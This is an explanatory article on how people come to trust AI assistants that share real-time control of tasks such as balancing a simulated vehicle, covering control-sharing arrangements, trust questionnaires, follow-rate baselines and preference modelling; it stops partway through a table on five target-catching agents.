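# Trust between people and AI assistants that share control of a task in real time

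## What joint control is and what trust in a partner means

In joint control, a person and an AI assistant both influence the same task while it runs. For example, a person might use a joystick to balance an unstable vehicle while an assistant helps. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated version of this task. The vehicle topples left or right like a pole standing on its end, and the screen gives the person poor information about which way is up. The assistant displays a left or right arrow when the vehicle leans too far or a crash looks likely.

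The setting is a stand-in for flying an aircraft. *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration report that spatial disorientation, in which a pilot misjudges the aircraft's speed, position or orientation, accounted for 367 fatal accidents in general aviation between 2003 and 2021. A computer that measures tilt and speed directly is not subject to the pilot's illusions, so it can help, but whether the pilot accepts that help in time depends partly on trust.

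### Four ways to share the controls

Under *advice only*, the assistant displays a suggestion, and only the person moves the vehicle. The arrows are an example, since they affect the vehicle only if the person acts on them.

With *blended commands*, the computer combines the person's joystick movement and the assistant's command into one instruction, usually a weighted average. If the person steers left and the assistant steers right, the vehicle does something in between. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered a robot arm whose direction of travel was a mixture of the two commands. The idea goes back to Dragan and Srinivasa, who formalised it as "policy blending". *SAPS* (2026) still uses it to blend a person's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model.

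In an *assistant override*, the assistant's command temporarily replaces the person's. Mannan treats this as the last resort for a pilot who is about to crash. An override can also be selective. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people pressed keys to move a dot to a goal, and the computer prevented the dot from moving away from the goal whatever they pressed.

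With *split controls*, the person and the assistant each operate different controls. The person might steer while the assistant handles the throttle. In robotics, the person may position a robot's hand while the robot sets its angle or grip force, as Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a prosthetic wrist that works the same way. A vision system turns the wrist as it nears an object, while the user decides when to move to the next phase and completes the grasp.

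Real systems do not always keep to one arrangement. For example, a blend becomes an override when the assistant's weight reaches 100%. *BlenDAgger* (2026) is a method that lets a person correct a robot as it works. It computes a separate blend for each group of controls and gives the person more weight when they push hard or depart from what the robot was about to do. Roboticists call most of these arrangements "shared autonomy" or "shared control", and they call the rule that allocates authority "arbitration". *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) surveys arbitration rules, some of which take a model of trust as an input, so a poor account of trust can change how the machine moves.

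The arrangement also determines what a person can refuse. A pilot can simply ignore an arrow, but has to push against a blended command to resist it, and cannot refuse an override until it ends. Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems that often override people without a clear justification frustrate them and erode their trust.

### What real time changes

A person steering with a joystick has to decide more or less in advance whether to follow the assistant's arrows, because there isn't time to check each one, as there usually is with written advice. When Mannan and colleagues simulated human pilots, they assumed a reaction time of about 0.4 seconds, which is fast for an average person. The assistant begins to display arrows when the vehicle is 15° off balance, even without a crash warning. By their equation of motion, a vehicle at rest at that angle takes roughly 0.65 seconds to reach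 the crash boundary at 60° if nobody corrects it. By the time the person's hand moves, the vehicle is at about 29° and falling at some 80° per second, and the remaining quarter of a second is too short to judge whether the arrow is right.

Feedback is also continuous. Each correction starts before the last has played out, so a suggestion never plainly turns out right or wrong. People also have only a rough sense of how much the assistant is doing. Collier and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of grasps in which the robot's share of control differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half answered correctly when the shares differed by 0.2, but most called the two equal when the difference was 0.1. Most users would therefore probably not notice if a designer changed an assistant's share by 0.1.

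People acting together also cannot accurately tell whose action caused what, because they cannot see each other's intentions or motor commands (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*). Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*. Their 67 participants played short games alongside a computer-generated partner and received one joint score per round, which combined the two performances, weighted by how much control each party had. Participants became good at predicting the joint score but were worse at working out their own skill, the partner's skill and their own degree of control.

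This happens because, when control is shared equally, a score of 60 can come from a person at 80 and a partner at 40, or from the reverse. Some participants got around this by playing badly on purpose to see how the score changed. This is sensible in a game with rounds, but in an unstable vehicle it causes a crash. But continuous steering also gives people many more observations than a game with rounds, so Spiering and colleagues' result does not show how large the confusion is when people steer with a joystick.

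People can mistake the assistant's work for their own. Ueda and colleagues had participants follow a moving target with a joystick, without telling them that a computer was removing some of their error. Participants felt more control over the cursor when they had this help, and the feeling declined only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error. Collier and colleagues found the opposite with their robot arm, where people felt less in control as the robot's share grew. Secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which help raised the feeling of control even among people who knew about it. A more likely explanation is that the cursor went where people were trying to move it, while the arm sometimes moved in a direction they had not commanded. If so, people may give an assistant little credit for help that closely matches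 what they intend.

### Trust, reliance, preference and performance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most widely used account of trust in machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold when a person and an assistant share control of a task. The term does not apply when nothing is at stake or the person does not depend on the assistant.

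Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as following an arrow or leaving the assistant in control. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. If a pilot believes every arrow but reacts too late, the data will look as if the pilot believed none of them.

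The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. The difference may be slight for a person choosing a business partner. It is larger in joint control, because a disoriented person may follow an assistant's arrow only because they have no better idea. Under Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, this person can be described as relying on the assistant without trusting it much.

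Preference is which of two or more assistants a person chooses, by statement or by action. Performance is how well the person and the assistant do the task between them, for instance how often the vehicle crashes. It is tempting to assume that all four rise together, and Mannan and colleagues' study is a good reason not to. Twenty people balanced the vehicle with one assistant and then with a version of it retrained on human data. Afterwards:

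- 70% preferred the retrained version and 15% the original, with the rest undecided.
- The share who reported high trust went from 25% to 30%, which is one person. The share who reported little or none fell from 40% to 25%.
- People followed the retrained assistants about 7% less than the original ones.
- Performance depended on the measure and on the type of assistant. Some types had been better than others at preventing crashes, and that advantage often vanished or reversed with retraining, while other types became better at damping the vehicle's swings.

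A developer would have judged the retrained version a success from the preferences alone but a failure from the joystick logs alone. Participants always used the retrained version second, so order may explain part of their preference, and there were only 20 of them. Even so, the result suggests that none of these measures can substitute for the others.

Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries operated a robot arm either manually or with full automation. Automation took significantly less effort, but those who used manual control were more satisfied at the end. Mannan reports that people trust intuitive, unobtrusive help even when it does not objectively improve performance.

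### What trust rests on, and when it fits

Lee and See give three grounds for trusting a machine. *Performance* is how reliably, predictably and ably it has served the person's goals. *Process* is how it works, and whether that suits the situation and makes sense to the operator. *Purpose* is why it exists and whether the person is using it for what its designers intended. At the joystick, performance would be how often the arrows had led back to balance. Process would be whether the corrections were short taps or long, hard pushes. Purpose would be the knowledge that engineers built the assistant for disoriented pilots and for vehicles like this one.

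People infer one ground for trust from another, and trust that rests on a single ground is fragile. Process probably counts for more under joint control than it does with, say, an autopilot that flies alone. The person's own actions affect the record of performance, so the assistant's part in it is harder to judge, but the person can see how the assistant makes a correction each time it acts. Lee and See's review does not test this directly.

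Designers want calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the assistant can do, rather than high trust, so that the person relies on the assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overtrust exceeds the assistant's abilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. A follow rate, the share of suggestions after which the person acts as suggested within a set time, is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Mannan and colleagues estimated a follow rate of 44%, counting any movement in the suggested direction within 450 milliseconds. That rate is too low if most of the suggestions were right and too high if most were wrong. It is also only an estimate, since some of those movements would have happened without the suggestion.

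Lee and See add two finer distinctions, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's ability changes. A person who trusts a very good assistant and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment instead of the machine as a whole. With split controls, a user might reasonably trust a prosthesis to turn the wrist but not to judge the grip. If an assistant gives sound advice at a tilt of 20° and poor advice at 50°, the user's trust should change within a second, which is hard for anyone to do.

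*Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names the corresponding failures of behaviour. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

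Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a crash is imminent in 1% of moments, and a detector catches 90% of those but also fires in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 moments, it will give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its warnings are wrong even though the detector seems accurate. Mannan and colleagues faced this problem with their crash predictor. They let it trigger an arrow only when it put the chance of a crash above 80%, partly because they were concerned that false warnings would reduce the pilot's trust in the assistant. A threshold that high also blocks some correct warnings.

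### How the assistants learn

How an assistant controls a task depends heavily on how it was trained. A *reinforcement-learning assistant* learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Mannan and colleagues trained theirs in a simulation that imposed no penalty within 30° of the balance point and, beyond that, a penalty that grew with tilt, speed and joystick movement. The training used no human examples, and the standard versions learned to turn straight to the balance point and stay there, which is not how people balance.

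An *imitation-trained assistant* learns to reproduce recorded human actions. It predicts what a person would do next from the last fraction of a second of tilt, speed and joystick movement. It picks up the small intermittent corrections of skilled people and also some of their wobble. Its actions tend to be high in human-likeness, which means they are close to what people do in the same task by some stated measure. Inverse reinforcement learning combines the two methods by inferring from human recordings what reward people seem to be pursuing, then training an assistant to pursue it. Engineers can also replace the person with an imitation-trained model, called a *digital twin*, that controls the vehicle as a given kind of person would. This lets them try many assistants in simulation before recruiting anyone.

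*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a small set of new data. The assistants above were retrained on data from disagreement episodes, moments when the person and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, and the training moved the assistant towards what the person had done. This makes the assistant more like its partners, whether or not they were right. Mannan found that learning from people in this way brought an assistant's actions closer to human intuition but sometimes made it perform worse.

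It helps to distinguish co-performance, in which the person and the assistant do the task together and nobody retrains either of them, from co-training, in which one or both change through practice with the other. Inconsistent terminology in the literature makes this harder. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that researchers use "co-" to mean both "collaborative" and "mutual", and use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. In about 6% of the studies they reviewed, only one side adapted.

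## Measuring trust while both parties act

Trust is an attitude, so a joystick log can't record it directly. A tester can ask people about it, record what they do, or record bodily signals such as sweating, but things other than trust also affect all of these. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found 30 measures in research published up to June 2020. The most common was a scale that researchers had written themselves, often with a single question. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of studies of people and robots, also reports that more studies used custom questions (26.5%) than validated instruments (20.6%). Results are hard to compare when each study has its own questions, so a tester should start from existing ones.

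### What to ask

Bonnie Muir's survey of trust in automated systems is short and long established. Mannan adapted it for the balancing experiment. After the first session, participants answered four questions, each with seven possible answers:

- how far they could predict the AI's behaviour from moment to moment
- how far they could count on it to do its job
- how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future
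- how much they trusted it overall

Answers to the different trust questions tend to move together, even though a pilot can judge predictability from the last half-minute of steering and faith concerns situations the pilot has not met yet. Kohn and colleagues report that in a similar four-item scale by Lee and Moray, ratings of predictability and dependability mirrored the rating of trust, and many later researchers kept only the trust question. In the second session, Mannan also measured trust in each assistant with only the overall question, alongside a separate question about the assistant's effect on performance. The small rise in high trust after retraining comes from answers to that one trust question, which don't show whether people found the retrained assistant more predictable, more capable or neither.

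The most widely used questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". The two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95), so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. Researchers who follow them reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

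Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this scoring on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, one showing good behaviour and the other bad. In the bad videos, the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single underlying score reproduced the pattern of participants' answers poorly, with a value of 0.157 on a standard index of error where a good result is below 0.06. Separate scores for trust and distrust reduced this to 0.103, still above the threshold, but passed two other tests that the single score had failed. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately.

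A single trust score can hide large differences between people. Suppose one pilot averages 5 on the trust items and 5.4 on the distrust items, and another averages 3 and 2.6. The first pilot reports more trust and more distrust than the second, but both get a combined score of 4.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of items but kept the single score. They argue that the 12 items are internally consistent and that the split may only reflect the negative wording of the distrust items. Scharowski and colleagues reply in effect that trust and distrust also relate differently to people's emotions, which wording alone would not obviously explain. Separate scores are safer because a tester can combine them later.

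The questionnaire has other weaknesses. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that it is less sensitive than some alternatives and that its scores tend to be positive. McGrath and colleagues found that one of the trust items, "I am familiar with the system", correlated only weakly with the rest. That item is a particular problem when people practise with an assistant over several sessions. If a participant's familiarity rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, their trust score goes up by more than half a point.

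Later scales divide trust into more parts. Körber's questionnaire has 19 items on reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions and trust itself. *TailCue* (2025), a study of a robotic tail that lets automated vehicles signal to people, used part of it, including "The system reacts unpredictably" and "I can rely on the system". On Schaefer's scale for robots, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot behaves in a given way. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) paired Schaefer's scale with one for industrial robots that includes the item "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". People make a considered judgement of the robot's performance when they estimate percentages, but report how they felt working with it when they answer the item about movement.

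Which scale suits a test depends on what the designer has changed. If an assistant now corrects with short taps instead of long pushes, it may be just as reliable as before, so items on predictability or unease are more likely than items on reliability to pick up a difference. Researchers have also begun to write scales for particular uses. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI health advice. All the scales described above come from settings other than shared steering. Scharowski and colleagues' participants only watched videos, and McGrath and colleagues' only read short descriptions, so neither study shows how well the questions work for someone who has just struggled against a joystick.

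It is worth asking participants how confident they are in doing the task themselves, as well as how much they trust the AI. Lee and Moray proposed that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, so a trust rating alone may not predict what they do. It is also worth giving participants a short questionnaire, before the first trial, on how readily they trust machines in general. McGrath and colleagues found that this tendency usually correlated with trust in a particular AI, at least when the AI performed well, whereas a general tendency to trust other people mostly did not.

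### When to ask

People can't fill in a 12-item questionnaire while balancing an unstable vehicle. Kohn and colleagues point out that stopping a task to ask questions changes the task and can make people perform worse, but that if the questions wait until the end, people may misremember. Short trials, such as the 30-second ones Mannan and colleagues used, offer a way around this. A tester can ask one to three questions between trials and give the full questionnaire after the last trial with each assistant. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes a more demanding schedule, with a 14-item version of Schaefer's scale given at five points in the experiment.

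For pauses in the task, McGrath and colleagues cut Jian's questionnaire to three items, which ask how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. They tested both versions on descriptions of an assistant that recommends phone plans. The average score on the short version was 2.66 when the assistant's earlier advice had been bad and 5.22 when it had been good, compared with 3.45 and 5.05 on the full version. The two versions predicted about equally well whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendation, but the researchers call for tests against actual behaviour. All three items come from the trust half of the questionnaire, so anyone who wants to track distrust has to add an item for it.

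A single question about trust is even quicker to answer. Kohn and colleagues advise taking it from a validated scale instead of writing a new one. They note that single questions have worked well for measuring mental workload, but that their reliability for measuring trust needs more study.

Repeated ratings show how trust changes during a task, which a single final rating cannot. Suppose one participant rates their trust at 5 after each of five trials, while another gives 6, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their final ratings are identical, but the second participant lost trust sharply after the first trial and spent the rest of the session regaining it. Their averages, 5 and 4, reflect only part of this difference. Kohn and colleagues describe a related measure, the "area under the trust curve", which uses all the ratings over time and compares them with how reliable the machine was. Researchers also need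 repeated ratings to model how trust rises and falls.

Researchers have measured trust during a trial by asking participants only whether it has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since their last report. Participants using a joystick could answer with a thumb switch. These reports show the direction of a change but not its size, and if a participant forgets to report a fall, every later estimate will be too high. Each prompt also distracts from a task in which a quarter of a second matters. Ratings between trials are probably enough unless the tester needs to know how people react to a particular mistake.

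### What behaviour to log

Which behaviour is useful for measuring trust depends on how the person and the assistant share the controls. When the assistant suggests movements with arrows, researchers can record whether the person follows them. When the system blends both parties' commands, they can measure how often and how hard the person pushes against the assistant. When the assistant can override the person, they can record whether the person tries to cancel the override. When each party controls a different part of the task, they can record whether the person takes back the assistant's part.

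Kohn and colleagues separate compliance, which means acting on a recommendation, from reliance in a narrow sense, which means leaving the machine alone. They warn that accepting advice and taking over control may involve different decisions. An 80% follow rate with arrows is therefore not evidence of more trust than a 30% takeover rate with an override.

The tester should record the raw joystick position, tilt and speed throughout, along with the time and direction of every suggestion. The tester can try different definitions of following after the experiment.

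### Why a raw follow rate misleads

A person who ignores the arrows and pushes left or right at random will match half of them by chance. If they push within the time limit for only 70% of the arrows, they will match 35%.

Real pilots do not push at random, which makes the problem worse. A pilot who feels the vehicle leaning left will usually push right, and so will a good assistant. The two will often agree even if the pilot never looks at the arrow, and more often if the pilot is skilled. The 44% follow rate that Mannan and colleagues estimated could therefore be higher or lower than what the same people would have scored without arrows.

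A no-cue baseline measures how often a person's actions match the assistant's suggestions by coincidence. The assistant computes its suggestions as usual, but the software hides one in five at random. The baseline is the share of hidden suggestions that the person matches. Because the selection is random, hidden and visible suggestions occur at similar tilts, speeds and levels of fatigue. Hiding suggestions is safe in a simulator but not in an aircraft. Trials without any assistant can also provide a baseline, but the vehicle may spend more time at dangerous angles, so the tester has to compare moments with similar tilt and speed.

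A simple model turns the two rates into an estimate of how much the arrows matter. Suppose the person obeys the arrow on a share *c* of occasions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, which matches the arrow at the baseline rate *b*. The follow rate *f* is then

*f* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*, which gives *c* = (*f* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

With a follow rate of 75% and a baseline of 60%, *c* is 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%. The arrows determined about half of the movements that matched them. If *c* is clearly negative, people are moving against the arrows and the model does not apply.

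Doubling the time limit from 450 to 900 milliseconds will count slow followers but also more accidental matches, so the baseline needs the same limit. The tester should also state what the rate is a percentage of. Mannan's appendix describes following as a proportion of the trial, and arrows were visible for only about 72% of it, so on that reading people followed about 61% of the time that an arrow was visible.

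Some researchers count compliance only when the person and the machine initially disagreed, as Kohn and colleagues note. In a joystick balancing task, this would mean counting only the arrows that appear while the person is pushing the other way. This removes many cases of simple agreement, but people constantly change direction while balancing and would have made some of those reversals without the arrow. The stricter count therefore still needs a baseline for how often people reverse when no arrow appears.

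### Separating right suggestions from wrong ones

Even a corrected follow rate does not show whether the suggestions people follow are the right ones. For example, an assistant might make 200 suggestions, 150 right and 50 wrong, and two people might respond as follows. A response is correct if the person follows a right suggestion or pushes the other way after a wrong one.

| | Person A | Person B |
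|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed, out of 150 | 120 (80%) | 135 (90%) |
| Wrong suggestions followed, out of 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 (20%) |
| Follow rate | 75% | 72.5% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 20 points | 70 points |
| Correct responses, out of 200 | 140 (70%) | 175 (87.5%) |

The two have almost the same follow rate, and by that measure A seems to trust the assistant slightly more. But A also follows most of the wrong suggestions, while B rejects four out of five of them. Someone who obeyed every arrow would respond correctly 150 times, more than A does.

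The baseline shows how much the arrows helped each person. Suppose the hidden suggestions show that both people, on their own, push the right way 70% of the time. Each would then have made 140 correct responses out of 200 without arrows. The right arrows added 15 correct responses for A, and the wrong ones took away 15, so A gained nothing overall from an assistant that was right three times out of four. B gained 35 correct responses. Because gains and losses can cancel out, testers should calculate the baseline separately for right and wrong suggestions.

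The tester needs a standard for "right" that does not come from the assistant itself. Mannan and colleagues call a push destabilising when the vehicle is already leaning and falling in that direction. If the vehicle is swinging back towards balance too fast, a push in the direction of the lean can sensibly slow it down, so a push towards the balance point is not always right. In a simulator, the tester can restart from the moment of each suggestion, try both directions and see which leads to a better position a second later. If the results are about equal, the suggestion counts as neither right nor wrong.

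It is harder to measure how often people follow wrong suggestions when the assistant is seldom wrong. With 50 wrong suggestions, an estimate that someone follows 60% of them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 200 suggestions include only about 10 wrong ones, and the standard error rises to about 15 points. The real uncertainty is larger because suggestions a moment apart are not independent. Testers can insert wrong suggestions on purpose, but this makes the assistant less reliable and may lower the trust they are trying to measure.

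### Disagreements, takeovers and monitoring

Disagreements are easy to detect, but the count depends heavily on how an episode is defined. Mannan and colleagues sampled the joystick 200 times a second, so a one-second conflict can count as one episode or as 200 conflicting samples. A tester should merge neighbouring conflicting samples into one episode, ignore tiny movements and report episodes per minute. Recording who gave way and who was right also helps.

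A person can disagree with an assistant about steering without distrusting it. In one of Mannan and colleagues' tasks, the assistant steered while the person indicated with a joystick which way they would push. One type of reinforcement-learning assistant averaged 132 disagreements, against about 28 for each imitation-trained type. Yet when people steered and saw arrows from the assistant, they followed that same reinforcement-learning type more than any other. The tasks were different and only a few people used each type, but a tester who logged only disagreements would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who logged only how much people followed the arrows.

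Takeovers are stronger evidence of distrust. According to Kohn and colleagues, Lee and Moray proposed that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching, so a takeover suggests distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance. The absence of takeovers is much weaker evidence of trust, since the person may be too busy to intervene. Researchers can check for this by making the assistant fail on purpose and recording how often people notice.

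A quick response can be a sign of higher or lower trust, depending on what the person is responding to. If they respond quickly to a suggestion, this suggests trust, because they did not stop to consider it. Reacting quickly to a failure suggests that they were keeping watch, which is a sign of lower trust. According to Kohn and colleagues, the evidence on reaction times to events such as alarms is mixed.

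Researchers usually measure monitoring time with eye tracking. They treat longer and more frequent looks at what a machine is doing as a sign of lower trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes findings on this link as scarce, although its authors' earlier work had suggested that people look less at automation they trust more. The method works best when the machine's work has its own part of the screen, as it might with split controls. In the balancing task, the person has to watch the vehicle anyway, so looking at it is weak evidence of how much they trust the assistant.

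If the person is far away, the commands they send may be the only behaviour from which to measure trust. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) estimate trust from the timing and type of messages between a person and a group of search-and-rescue robots, such as instructions and requests for a robot's status. They must first fit their model to a period of past interaction, with starting values for trust that can come from a survey. The method therefore extends a questionnaire's measurements over time but does not replace the questionnaire.

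### Physiological measures

Researchers can record sweating, heart rate and brain activity without stopping the task, but these signals respond to much besides trust. Skin conductance rises with stress, excitement and mental effort, and a near-crash produces all three whether or not the person trusts the assistant. The electrodes for measuring it usually go on the hand, so a person using a joystick would have to wear them on the other hand.

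Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further, and doubt that either will ever be more than moderately related to trust. They see more promise in brain recordings but recommend them mainly for research into how trust works. Eye tracking is the only physiological measure they recommend for general use, alongside behaviour and ratings. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* relies mainly on questionnaires, on the grounds that the link between bodily states and trust is complex.

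### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Trust ratings and behaviour often disagree, which does not necessarily mean that either measure is faulty. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that, across people, trust in automation correlated quite weakly on average with dependence on it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that the machine's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the machine also affect dependence when the automation is always present. A low correlation across people does not show whether one person relies on an assistant more as their own trust in it grows. Finding out requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

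When people report high trust but follow few suggestions, the tester should check timing first. If many of their movements match the arrow just after the time limit, they are trying to follow it but are too slow. If not, their answer to the self-confidence question may explain the mismatch, because someone can trust an assistant and still trust their own steering more.

People who report low trust but follow many suggestions may just be steering the same way as the assistant, so the first step is to compare their rate of following with the baseline. If the rate is well above the baseline, they may be following out of necessity, as a disoriented pilot might. A workload questionnaire and easier trials can test this. If they follow far fewer suggestions once the vehicle is easier to balance, necessity is a better explanation than trust.

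Trust ratings can also fail to match performance because people do not know how well they did. In Mannan's flight-simulator study, the assistant made the most skilled participants worse on some measures, yet they reported higher trust. Mannan suspects that ratings would match performance more closely if participants learned their results after each task.

Averaging ratings and behavioural measures into one "trust score" would lose the information each provides separately. Researchers need ratings to support a claim that people trust an assistant, because behaviour alone can have other causes. To support a claim that people use it safely, they need to measure how often people follow its right and wrong suggestions, even if people rate it highly afterwards.

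## Measuring which assistant people prefer

A team choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know which one people would rather work with. Trust ratings measure this only indirectly, since a pilot may trust two assistants equally but prefer the one that makes steering less tiring. Testers can measure preference directly by asking people to rate assistants, choose between two or rank several, or by letting them pick the assistant they will work with next.

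### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to have people rate each assistant separately, then compare the average ratings. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) did this with 241 people who played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked their AI teammate.

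With ratings, a tester can add a third assistant later. But one person's 5 may be another person's 6, and the result of a game can affect every answer. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate rated their trust in the AI at 3.36 on average, against 2.44 for those who lost or drew. There were only 21 games, and the AI may have played better in the ones people won.

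In a forced choice, each person tries two assistants and names the one they prefer. This avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, but it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, and someone with no preference has to guess. A tester can allow "undecided" as an answer, as Mannan and colleagues did, or ask how strong the preference is on a scale that runs from one assistant to the other.

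People can also rank three or more assistants. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 66 people ranked three AI partners after playing with them, and the partners received 72.7%, 15.2% and 12.1% of the first places. Ranking four assistants is a quick way to collect six pairwise choices, but people must remember which assistant was which. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people played 12 one-minute rounds with four agents, and at the end they could describe only about 80% of the agents they had met.

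All of these methods measure *stated preference*, which is what people report. *Revealed preference* is what they choose when the choice has consequences, such as deciding whom they play with next. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) measured stated preference by asking people, after a negotiation game, which of three kinds of AI help they would want "if you were to play again". An adviser was the clear favourite. People's answers to a hypothetical question have no consequences for them, and they may give the answer they think the researchers want.

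A choice can be hard to interpret even when it has consequences for the person making it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes a game in which human players could strike a deal with a partner labelled human or one labelled AI. Of the two-player deals they made, 62.9% were with the partner labelled human. Both sides had to agree to a deal, so this share also depends on the partners' decisions. Labels may also influence the choice, so a tester who calls one assistant "human-trained" and the other "standard" may be measuring reactions to those names. Neutral names such as Green and Purple would be better.

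### Turning choices into a scale

The standard way to analyse pairwise choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each assistant a number, called its utility, and assumes that only the difference between two utilities affects how often people choose one assistant over the other:

log( *P*(X over Y) / *P*(Y over X) ) = *U*(X) − *U*(Y)

The left-hand side is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing X. In an experiment by Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, 82% of people chose one agent over another. The odds were 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4.6 is about 1.5, so the preferred agent's utility was about 1.5 higher.

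Utilities can be converted back to choice probabilities with the formula *P*(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*U*(X) − *U*(Y))). A utility difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing X, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equal steps in utility therefore change the percentage less as it approaches 100%.

Adding 10 to every utility would not change the predicted choices, so analysts need a rule to set the zero point. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data-science agents from people's pairwise choices, makes the utilities add up to zero. It also applies a small penalty to large utilities, because otherwise an agent that won all its comparisons would have infinite odds of winning and no usable score.

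We can use the same scale for rankings if each partner's share of first places is proportional to e^*U*. In Yang and colleagues' study, the most popular partner got 72.7% of first places and the next got 15.2%. The ratio is about 4.8, so their utilities differ by about 1.6. If people had to choose between those two, the model would predict that they choose the favourite 83% of the time.

When each person chooses only once, a large utility difference shows that people agree, but not that anyone feels strongly. An 82% result could come from people who all have a mild preference. A 50% result could mean that nobody cares, or that half the people love X and the other half love Y. The difference matters to a developer because it would make sense to offer both assistants in the second case. Asking the same people to choose again after more practice would help distinguish the two cases.

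### Five agents in a target-catching game

Mayer and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the 287 who gave complete responses. Each person shared a circular arena with an AI agent. Targets worth 0 to 15 points drifted across it in straight lines, and each player clicked a target to send their avatar to intercept it. A target disappeared once either player caught it. The goal was a high team score, though the screen also showed each player's score.

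Each person played with the same two of the five agents in both halves of the experiment. At most 5 targets were present at a time in one half, and at most 15 in the other. With 5, the players often went for the same target, while 15 were usually enough for both. In each half, people played a three-minute round with each agent, rated both on eight statements, chose the one they preferred and explained why. The agents had new colours in the second half so that people would judge them afresh.

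All five agents used the same planning method, which looked for the best sequence of up to three targets. They differed in which targets they considered, how they valued them and how soon they moved on. Each percentage in the table is an agent's average over its four possible opponents.

| Agent | How it behaved | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took the best targets, whatever the person was pursuing | 20% | 23% |
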